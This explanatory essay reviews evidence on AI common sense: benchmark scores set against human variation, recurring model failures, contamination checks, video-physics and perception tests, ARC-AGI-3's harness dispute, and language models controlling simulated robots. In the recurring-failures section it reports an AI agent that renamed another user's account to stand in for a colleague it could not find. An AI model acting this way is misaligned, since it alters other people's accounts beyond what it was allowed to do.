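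Of 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third. Within a model family, scores tended to rise by 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. But some small, older models beat much more capable ones, and scores had no clear relationship to how much users liked a model's answers in ordinary conversations.

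Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to compare models with a single level of human performance, because people differ so much. A model that passes the human average on SimpleBench has outscored only some of the people in one small group. Reporting where a model falls within the range of human scores would be more informative. For example, a model could be described as scoring higher than 60% of adults instead of as "below human" or "above human", and readers could decide which adults matter for the job.

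The study probably exaggerates how much people differ. A score based on 50 statements can easily be off by six points by chance, so people with equally good judgement would get different scores. Many of the statements are proverbs or opinions. Someone can think talent matters more than showing up without misunderstanding anything, and a model that disagrees with the majority about this may be no worse at running a household.

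The argument against a single human level is strongest for social norms and sayings, where cultural differences also matter most. Someone who gets a question about physical events wrong will usually accept the correction, so it still makes sense to ask what share of those questions a careful adult gets right.

### The argument from recurring failures

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis think we can learn more from models' mistakes than from their scores. When they tested GPT-3 in 2020, it often got basic facts about the world wrong. By the end of 2024, newer models no longer made the same mistakes, but they made others. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Marcus and Davis also describe an AI agent in a simulated company that couldn't find a colleague it needed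 to ask a question in the chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

They accept that developers can fix any one of these, but argue that new examples keep turning up because nobody has found a robust solution. If a model understood how objects are arranged in space, it wouldn't need to learn about the astronaut, because it could work out what is visible from where. A model that has to learn each case separately must lack the general ability.

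This is a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but the pattern would also appear if models were improving quickly. Suppose people ask a model a billion questions a day and it gives an absurd answer to one in a million. That is 1,000 absurd answers a day. If the rate fell by 90%, there would still be 100 a day, enough for people to keep posting new examples on social media. To show that models lack an ability, Marcus and Davis would need to show that the failures are frequent, or that they share a cause that new models have not reduced.

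Marcus and Davis expect developers to fix well-known failures, so pointing out that developers soon fix every one doesn't by itself answer their argument. The same applies to Google's statement that leading models made significant progress on Humanity's First Exam in the six months before its release. The important question is whether the fixes also remove mistakes that nobody has published.

Another reply is that people fail trick questions too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. They recognise a familiar question and give the familiar answer. Tang explains in much the same way why models advise walking to the car wash. So a wrong answer to a trick question doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks the knowledge.

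But this reply applies to only some of the failures. The agent that renamed a user had an ordinary work problem, not a trick question, and nearly any employee would have seen that changing the name on an account doesn't change whose account it is. People also tend to catch such mistakes once they act on them. For example, someone who absent-mindedly walks to the car wash will notice on arrival that they didn't bring the car.

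### Telling a patch from a general gain

A model may correctly answer a published question it once failed for different reasons. The question and its answer may have ended up in the training data, so that the model memorised them. Developers may have trained the model on thousands of similar questions. Or they may have improved it more broadly, in a way that also helps with questions they never thought of. All three raise the score on the published question, so testers have to use other questions to tell them apart.

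| Questions used for the new test | If the model memorised the answer | If developers trained it on that type | If the gain is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published question | Better | Better | Better |
| New questions of the same type | Little change | Better | Better |
| Near-copies with a different right answer | Often worse | Usually better | Better |
| Other types, written later by other people | Little change | Little change | Better |

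Near-copies are especially useful for exposing a fix that has gone too far. Someone who wants to buy a gift voucher from a car wash 50 metres away should walk, since they don't need the car. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will get this wrong. Winograd schemas also pair nearly identical questions that have different answers.

Memorisation seems to explain part of some scores. Balepur and colleagues found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, appear on the internet. Across the tests they checked, models tended to do better on questions that were online. Those questions might also be easier, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much models have memorised.

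Humanity's First Exam is harder to memorise. According to Rojas, Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private and has published the other 112. If a company's next model improved greatly on the public prompts but hardly at all on the private ones, memorisation would be the likely cause. Similar gains on both would rule out memorisation as the main explanation, but developers could still train on thousands of questions of the same types, because those types are public. Only new types of question would show whether the improvement extends beyond them.

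Testers also have to allow for luck. When they build a test from one model's mistakes, some of those mistakes are slips that the same model wouldn't repeat. The next model will then look better even if it has the same ability. Running the old model again on the same questions shows how much of the gain comes from luck. It also helps to include questions chosen without checking whether models failed them.

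Testers should also keep the prompt and the harness the same. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), warns that gains on reasoning tests may come from better prompts, looking things up, or the structure of a particular test.

Finally, researchers could measure how many questions people have to try to find one that a model gets wrong, which would add the failure rate missing from Marcus and Davis's argument. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a competition that runs until 15 December 2026. The organisers could record the number of attempts per failure and repeat the competition every year under the same rules. If people needed 20 attempts per failure in 2026 and 2,000 in 2028, there would still be new examples to publish, but they would have become much harder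 to find.

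## Pictures, video and unfamiliar games

Most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misread pictures, a weakness that text-only questions can't reveal. A model can learn from text that a toy box is bigger than a pen without having to find a box in a room or judge its size. Researchers have tried to stop models from relying on such knowledge by testing them with video clips of physical events, photographs of everyday scenes, and games with unexplained rules.

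### Impossible events

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists time how long they look at events. Infants a few months old tend to look longer at an event that breaks an expectation, such as a box that stays up with almost nothing under it. AI researchers have adapted this violation-of-expectation method for models that predict video. They show the model part of a clip, let it predict what comes next, and treat the size of its error as a measure of surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that this assumes a model that has captured real physics will be less surprised by possible events than by impossible ones.

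Suppose a screen rises in front of a ball on the floor, then drops to show that the ball has vanished. A model that has learned that hidden objects persist should make a larger prediction error than if the ball were still there. But the error might also be larger because an empty floor is harder for the model to predict. To rule this out, researchers add two clips that start with an empty floor. The errors below are invented.

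| Before the screen rises | After it drops | Possible? | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Yes | 0.20 |
| Ball | No ball | No | 0.31 |
| No ball | No ball | Yes | 0.12 |
| No ball | Ball | No | 0.26 |

This model passes because its error is larger for the impossible ending of each starting scene. A model whose error was larger whenever the floor was empty would get the first pair right and the second wrong, scoring 50%.

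The original test of this kind, IntPhys, used simple scenes, and Meta's video model V-JEPA scored 98.3%. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 clips that are more realistic, many with a moving camera and with objects that stay hidden for longer. The same version of V-JEPA got 53.8% of the main set right, where guessing would get 50%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, did best among the models, with 57.5% on the main set and 56.4% on 344 clips whose answers the researchers kept private. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered in words, scored 55.6% and 56.1% on the two sets. People scored 96.4% and 92.4%.

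The human figures come from a majority vote of three people per clip, so an average individual would probably score somewhat lower, but still far above 56%. The models may have failed as much from poor memory as from a poor understanding of physics. Some can process only 16 frames at a time, and Bordes and colleagues think scores fell partly because objects stayed hidden for longer. A robot that forgot what was behind the screen would make the same mistakes as one that didn't understand physics.

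Later researchers have questioned the surprise measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues that testers usually average the error over large parts of the picture, so errors elsewhere in the scene can hide the error from the missing ball. Researchers can avoid this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible from impossible events using the model's internal activity instead of its prediction error. The results were not much better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55–68% on IntPhys 2 for several video generators and other video models. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), probes of a large version of V-JEPA 2 got about 58%, although they could identify which of four visual styles a clip had with 98% accuracy. A flawed measure of surprise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

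Video generators also make visible errors of this kind. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a clip in which the generator Seedance 2.5 had to hide three objects behind a screen and then reveal them. It drew an oversized screen over an empty part of the scene while the objects stayed visible beside it. When the screen moved away, all three objects appeared where it had been.

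### Whether the box will fall

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models can predict what will happen, rather than judge a finished clip, using 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one pair, a box sticks out over the edge of a table, not quite far enough to fall in one picture and just far enough in the other. A video model generates what happens next from each picture, and two language models report what the box did. The model gets credit for a pair only if both videos end correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always made the box fall would score zero.

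The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. It scored 31.3% on real-world scenes, but no model scored more than 5.3% on simulated ones. A model can fall below 25% if it tends to give both pictures the same ending. Counting videos with an unclear outcome as wrong also lowered the scores somewhat.

Luo and colleagues also moved objects the same distance without crossing the threshold at which the outcome changes. The video models changed their endings about as often for these moves as for the ones that crossed it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was given the same pictures but answered in words, changed its answer for 61% of the moves that crossed the threshold and only 15% of the others. A program-writing agent that measured the picture came close to finding the true threshold. Passing its measurements to a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

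So the pictures contained enough information, and the physics was easy once somebody had measured the scene. The video models could also draw most of the outcomes. The best model's score rose to 73.7% when the researchers stated the right outcome in the prompt. The models' main failure was in predicting the outcome from the picture.

Luo's team concludes that training a model to predict the next frame does not force it to extract the facts that determine what happens. LeCun objects to predicting pixels for a similar reason and recommends predicting summaries of scenes instead. But V-JEPA 2, which does this, scored only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, so his alternative has not solved the problem yet.

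### Where people keep the painkillers

A guest who needs a bottle opener in an unfamiliar kitchen usually has some idea which drawer to try. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) introduces a test of this ability, the Stored Household Item Challenge. Volunteers photographed 74 kitchens and marked where they kept things such as painkillers, screwdrivers, bottle openers and plastic containers. Each of the resulting 100 questions consists of a photograph and the name of an item. The answer is one of the drawers or cupboards in the photograph, which shows about 19 on average.

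| Who or what chose | Correct | How it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 27%, 36% and 38% | Picked a marked container |
| NOAM (picture turned into text) | 23% | Picked from a written list |
| Grounding-DINO, an object detector | 13% | Picked one of the containers it detected |
| GPT-4o | 8% | Gave coordinates for a box around the container |
| Five other vision-language models | 1–5% | Gave coordinates for a box around the container |
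| Random choice | 6% | Picked a detected container |

NOAM, the researchers' own method, first uses a detector to find the containers. Software then describes each one in words, for example as a narrow, tall cupboard door above the counter and close to the sink. A language model that never sees the photograph chooses from the descriptions. NOAM was right almost four times as often as random choice.

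This suggests that the language model had useful knowledge of where people keep things, and that the vision-language models went wrong in applying such knowledge to the picture. They may have misread the layout of the kitchen. They may also have chosen the right cupboard but drawn the box badly, since an answer counted only if the box closely overlapped the correct container. The object detector's results offer some evidence for the second explanation. Even when the researchers left the item's name out of its instructions, it scored 10%, about the same as GPT-4o.

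Researchers could separate the two explanations by numbering the containers in the photograph and asking each model for a number. Until someone does that, the 1–8% scores are poor evidence that models lack common sense about kitchens. NOAM's lead over GPT-4o was also not statistically significant after Levi Richter and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

The people scored low because households differ, and the three often disagreed with one another. Nobody can tell from a photograph that a particular family keeps its screwdrivers beside the cutlery. A person who guesses wrong opens another drawer, so it would be fairer to score a robot on how many drawers it opens before finding the object than on a single guess.

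### What people see at a glance

None of those models is from 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones on 522 pictures and short videos. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a video stops chasing a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another language model checks whether each answer contains every required point.

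Twenty people averaged 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra did best among 25 models, with 53.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 44.6%. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so it could not have done well on word knowledge alone. People scored higher than they would have on a random sample of such questions, because reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks and required unanimous agreement on the right answer. But that selection doesn't explain why the models did so much worse than people on the same tasks.

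Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Models misjudged something visible in 53% of them, such as the size of an object or which way it was facing. In 41%, they failed to infer something outside the picture, such as a motive or an earlier event. Faulty reasoning from correct facts accounted for only 5%. The 53% share for perception is high, given that the reviewers had already rejected tasks that depended purely on sharp eyesight.

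Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Developers could not have trained these models on the published questions, because the test came out after the models did. The scores are therefore some evidence that recent gains carry over to tests other people write later, which Dreyfus's argument gives no reason to expect. But the best model still scored almost 40 points below people.

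### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without words or realistic pictures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the software engineer François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so the player has unlimited time to think. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

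The designers tried to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that some things are inside others, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level.

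The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. Thinking and calculation do not count as actions. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for five fifteenths.

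ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as humans took. A model that finished every level just within this limit would score about 4%, so the early scores below 1% mean that models finished very few levels.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
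| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 3 September 2026 | 99.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score when the test came out, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Models were then compared with the second-best of ten human players. By April, ARC Prize was using roughly the median of the players who finished the level, which is an easier standard to match. Opus 4.6 had also moved into first place by then.

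### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize originally kept scores obtained with a harness off its official leaderboard. It had tested a harness that Duke University researchers built with a few of the public games in mind. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a handcrafted strategy can work on some games without helping on unfamiliar ones, so such scores are a poor measure of a model's general ability.

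OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) raises a different complaint, that the official set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The company argued that models do best when they can remember what they have done. It changed two general settings. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long, where the official set-up cut it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold rise, not the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the figures may not come from the same set of games.

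Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He accepted that using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but thought this was tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2%, with a footnote about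 Astra's settings. That comparison mixes a difference between models with a difference between harnesses.

For comparing machines with people, though, the higher figure is at least as relevant. People remember what they were thinking from one key press to the next, and the extra features supply no hints about the games. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so the high score was not a lucky run. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests that Astra could work out the games, and that it lost most of its points with the Standard harness because it kept losing its earlier reasoning.

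### Whether such games test common sense

The best reason to think unfamiliar games test common sense is that the player has to learn from very little experience. A model can't look up the rules, and trying every key at random wastes actions. It has to work out which objects matter, guess what they do and test the guess, much as a person does with an unfamiliar tap or door handle. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

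But developers may have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, though the test can't show what Anthropic did. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected something similar about its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 had matched their number codes to the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code.

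Researchers also disagree about what held the early models back. ARC Prize ruled out perception, because Opus 4.6 could win through the same interface when someone gave it a good strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion after testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, with the board presented in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when the board was a grid of numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it was a picture, compared with about 10 for a person. This is weak evidence, because Banwait tried each form only once. A freely downloadable model with Banwait's perception software later scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where an earlier prize-winner had scored 1.21, but the two systems also used different language models.

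Even if training on similar games explains none of the gains, the games leave out most of what people mean by common sense. Their designers excluded everyday facts, language and customs. The rules never change by chance, every game has a definite goal, and a player can think for an hour before moving. Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance hardly arises, because everything that matters is on a small grid or in its recent history. In this respect the games resemble the micro-worlds of the 1960s, although their players did not have to discover the rules of those worlds. ARC Prize acknowledges similar limits in its test and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

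Astra's own results support this. It scored 99.9% on these games but only 53.6% on the pictures and videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Its notes on the games help explain the difference. Astra invented a compact, algebra-like shorthand to record the exact coordinates of each object, the rules it had found and its next moves. This works well on a grid, where the model receives the exact position of every object. A photograph of a street doesn't come with coordinates, so before a model can calculate whether a car will fit into a space, it has to judge the size of both by eye.

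## Language models and robot models in simulated homes

GPT-6 Astra often misjudged sizes and positions in photographs. A robot in a kitchen has to judge both before every movement, and its mistakes change the scene. If it knocks over a bottle, for example, the bottle stays in the way. Researchers often test models on such tasks in simulated homes, where nobody has to clean up after a mistake and a program can check whether a cup reached the shelf.

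### Two kinds of controller

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-layer design for humanoid robots. At the top, a language model that can interpret pictures works out what the person wants and what to do next. In the middle, a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement commands. At the bottom, a third program drives the joints and keeps the robot upright. Researchers disagree about whether the middle layer is still necessary now that top-layer models have become so capable.

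*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an article in the robotics newsletter Understanding Robots, describes how a Google system called SayCan used a language model in 2022 to break a job into steps. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, but other software had to make the robot pick it up. A year later, Google researchers took a language model with vision and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. It output a series of numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

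The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and could give only one to three commands a second, so later models of this kind have been smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and plans a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra probably has trillions of parameters. The small models move well because they have learned from many demonstrations, but they have less general knowledge to draw on when a job is long or the setting is new.

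A language model can also control a robot without the middle layer. It can output the gripper's next position, write a program that moves the robot, or call ready-made functions such as "grasp" and "walk to". The main drawback is speed. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that models usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images, and longer if they reasoned first. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. Testers therefore often pause the simulator until the model responds, which shows what the model could do if it were hundreds of times faster.

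### Language models before Astra

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published results for Anthropic from Embody, a test suite in which twelve language models controlled a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a robot arm and simple devices such as a pendulum. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest combined score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview had the highest, 0.389. The combined score averages results as different as keeping a ball in the air and putting a plate on a stove, so 0.389 doesn't mean Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

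The results for the arm, which are easier to interpret, come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, many of them in kitchens. The model itself chose each movement of the gripper, then received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of the objects. Mythos Preview completed 5.5% of its 200 attempts, and several models completed none. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots.

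Much of the difficulty was in seeing exactly where things were. On ten of the tasks, the researchers gave the models a pointer that they could move around the picture from the gripper's camera to identify an object and get its distance. With the pointer, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled object outlines made little difference, perhaps because they spread the information over the whole picture. These results fit those from Humanity's Sixth Sense, where misjudging something visible was the most common cause of wrong answers.

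MolmoAct's 86% is less impressive than it looks because the tasks were familiar. When Berman and colleagues gave it three new tasks in the same scenes, it completed none. They also had language models accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On the familiar tasks, every language model made MolmoAct's performance worse. Mythos Preview, for example, too often overrode correct movements. On the new tasks, Mythos Preview was the only language model that solved a substantial share. In the summer of 2026, the robot model had skills it couldn't transfer to slightly different tasks, while the best language model could sometimes work out what a new task required but had little skill of its own.

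Legged robots were harder. Several models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but none got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. When the models could steer the four-legged robot through a ready-made walking controller, they managed simple navigation but tended to lose track of where the robot was. Every model did better when told which way the robot was facing. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded on a long course that they had to plan in advance from a map, even after 20 practice runs.

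Later Claude models did better on the simple devices mainly because they learned more from failed attempts. Their first attempts were hardly better than those of older models, except that Mythos Preview often balanced the pendulum straight away. Learning from failure is useful when a model is developing a program in a simulator, where failed attempts do no damage, but less useful when a robot is holding someone's glass and a failed attempt could break it.

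### How Astra overtook the specialised models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after the Embody results, and it soon topped the leaderboard of RoboDojo, a test by researchers from several universities. *RoboDojo*, the paper that introduced the test, covers 30 robot controllers, in simulation and on physical robots. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the simulated part has 42 tasks in five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks. Astra had the highest average score despite doing badly on tasks that need precise movement, such as putting tubes in a rack.

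Astra won because many of the other tasks require some knowledge or reasoning but only simple movements. In one, the robot must arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did very well on these tasks. The best specialised models were more precise but couldn't handle changes in the instruction's meaning.

Because the two kinds of model have such different strengths, the choice of tasks can decide the ranking. As a made-up example, suppose that 12 of the 42 tasks depend on knowledge and 30 on precision. A language model that scores 90% on the knowledge tasks and 20% on the precision tasks averages 40%, while a robot model that scores 10% and 45% averages 35%. If six tasks depended on knowledge and 36 on precision, the language model would average 30% and the robot model 40%. Understanding Robots suggests that even a couple more tasks of the kind Astra found hard might have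 put another model first. RoboDojo's organisers have since separated systems such as Astra from the specialised models on the leaderboard.

Astra had a larger lead in a second simulated test. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), an article from a Hong Kong technology site, reports that Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of tasks in which a robot handles objects. Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly, and in 74.8% when it worked as an agent in a continuous session of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia did not run it alongside Astra. The two that Nvidia did run scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

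Working as an agent gained Astra an extra 8.5 points, but each completed task cost about $36.40, compared with $1.96 under direct control. Even under direct control, Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per response, while the specialised models took milliseconds.

These results are evidence that progress in language models is relevant to physical skill. Nvidia controlled the robot through written instructions and gave Astra no further training on robot data. Astra's original training may have included some robot data, since OpenAI had a robotics team until 2026, when it merged the team into other departments. The company said it did so because general models such as Astra could be applied directly to robots. But Astra's weakness in precise tasks on RoboDojo fits what Brooks and Goldberg would expect, since contact and errors of a few millimetres matter most in those tasks.

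### Where the 12% figure comes from

Most of these tasks are short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports results for both short and long tasks. RLBench is a simulated test with 18 short tasks, such as picking up objects, stacking them and operating simple mechanisms. Systems learn each task from 100 demonstrations. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026.

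BEHAVIOR-1K is much harder. Its 1,000 activities in simulated homes are based on a survey of which household jobs people would like robots to do. The robot has to move around the home and complete many steps. In a 2025 competition, the winning team's robot fully completed 12.4% of the tasks.

The 12.4% success rate, like the 89.4% on RLBench, comes from a simulator. The report's own summary nevertheless says that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", and contrasts this with RLBench to illustrate the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The tasks are real only in the sense that people want them done. The two figures compare short, practised tasks with long ones that involve moving around a home, so they can't show how much performance drops between simulation and reality.

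The winning team also had a partial-credit score (Q-score) of about 26%. Completed tasks account for 12.4 points of this, and the other 13.6 came from tasks the robot left unfinished. Two other teams, Comet and SimpleAI Robot, completed similar shares of tasks, 11.4% and 10.8%, but their Q-scores were 25.1% and 15.9%. Comet's robot got much further into the tasks it failed, which is a reason to expect more from it later, but someone who wanted those tasks done would have noticed little difference between the two robots.

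### How errors add up over a long job

BEHAVIOR-1K and RLBench differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to task length. *LADDER* (2026) varies the length and keeps most other things the same. It counts length in actions, each of which moves one object to one place. One task might be to move a carrot, the next to move a carrot and a spoon, and so on up to ten actions in the same scene. Some tasks add conditions, such as a fixed order or an object that the robot must leave alone. There are 145 tasks, and each system makes 2,024 attempts.

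The table compares a specialised robot model that received the whole instruction with one that received it in steps. For the second, one language model split up the instruction, and another checked the camera picture after each step and had the robot retry any step that failed. The "expected" columns show what would happen if each action succeeded independently of the others and as often as a single action does on its own.

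| Actions | Whole instruction | Expected | One step at a time | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 64.3% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 45.4% | 8.3% | 33.2% |

When given the whole instruction, the robot model did far worse than accumulated errors can explain. It had learned from demonstrations of single actions, so an instruction with two parts was a new kind of problem. Splitting up the instruction removed most of this shortfall for two actions, but for five, the success rate was still well below the expected rate. Robots sometimes undid a step they had already completed, and language models are not very good at keeping track of such changes. When tested separately, the language models split up instructions correctly up to 93.1% of the time but judged the state of the scene correctly at most 70.8% of the time. The comparison between different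 numbers of actions is only rough, because some kinds of task, such as moving an object to one place and then another, need at least two actions.

The best-performing system did not use a specialised robot model. GPT-6 Astra chose one ready-made movement, received a new picture, then chose the next, and it completed about 62% of the tasks. The simulator made this easier by supplying exact distances to every visible surface and by pausing while Astra chose each movement.

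Even the best models completed only about a third of tasks with eight to ten actions, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, which describes *LADDER* as joint work by Nvidia and INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University. If each action succeeds independently with probability *p*, a nine-action task succeeds with probability *p*⁹. A success rate of one third then implies *p* ≈ 0.885, or a failure rate of about 11.5% per action. To complete nine-action tasks 95% of the time, the models would need *p* ≈ 0.994, or a failure rate of about 0.6%, roughly a twentieth as high.

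The same formula means that success on long tasks can rise quickly once single actions become fairly reliable. If the models completed 95% of actions, they would finish 63% of nine-action tasks, nearly double the present share. Someone who saw only the long-task scores might take this for a breakthrough, although the success rate on single actions had risen by less than seven percentage points.

For Astra, it is reasonable to assume that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others. At *LADDER*'s average length of 4.7 actions, a success rate of 88.5% per action would give about 56%, which is not far from Astra's actual 62%. But the 88.5% includes second attempts, since the system could look at the result of each movement and try again. A model could therefore get part of the way to 99.4% by noticing and correcting more of its mistakes, without moving more precisely.

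Cost is another obstacle. Fakti.bg reports that some models cost more than $6 per completed task on average, and that testing one on all the tasks would cost about $8,000.

### A humanoid that can't do the laundry

In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1. It has ten tasks:

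- playing a given melody on a toy piano
- making a checkmating move on a chessboard
- adding a number on an abacus
- carrying a box to a shelf
- putting a dish in a dishwasher
- putting laundry in a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor
- pouring water through a coffee dripper
- watering plants
- walking through a warehouse without moving any packages

The models write and run code to move the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. For each task, a model first gets five practice attempts, each in a different scene. It may keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. The overall score is the average over all ten tasks.

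Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists the scores of all nine models, three of which are newer versions of others on the list.

| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |

The other three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 45 and 49. Each later version scored at least 20 points higher than the earlier one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both came out in September, so two of these gains took less than three months. The developers could not have trained the models on the published test, which came out afterwards, but they may have used similar simulations. The G1 is a common research robot and also appears in Embody.

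Yet no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load the dishwasher, ten by each model, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

A robot can earn partial credit for a task it never finishes, which helps to explain how a model can score 71.0 and still fail at laundry. But partial credit supplied only about ten of GPT-6.2 Astra's points. The model fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, which gave it 61 points. The other 39 attempts earned an average of about 26 points out of 100.

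The averaging matters more. Laundry and the dishwasher are two of the ten tasks, so a model that scored zero on both could still average 80. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and all nine models succeeded every time in the warehouse. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%, which is more useful to someone buying a robot for housework than its score of 71.0.

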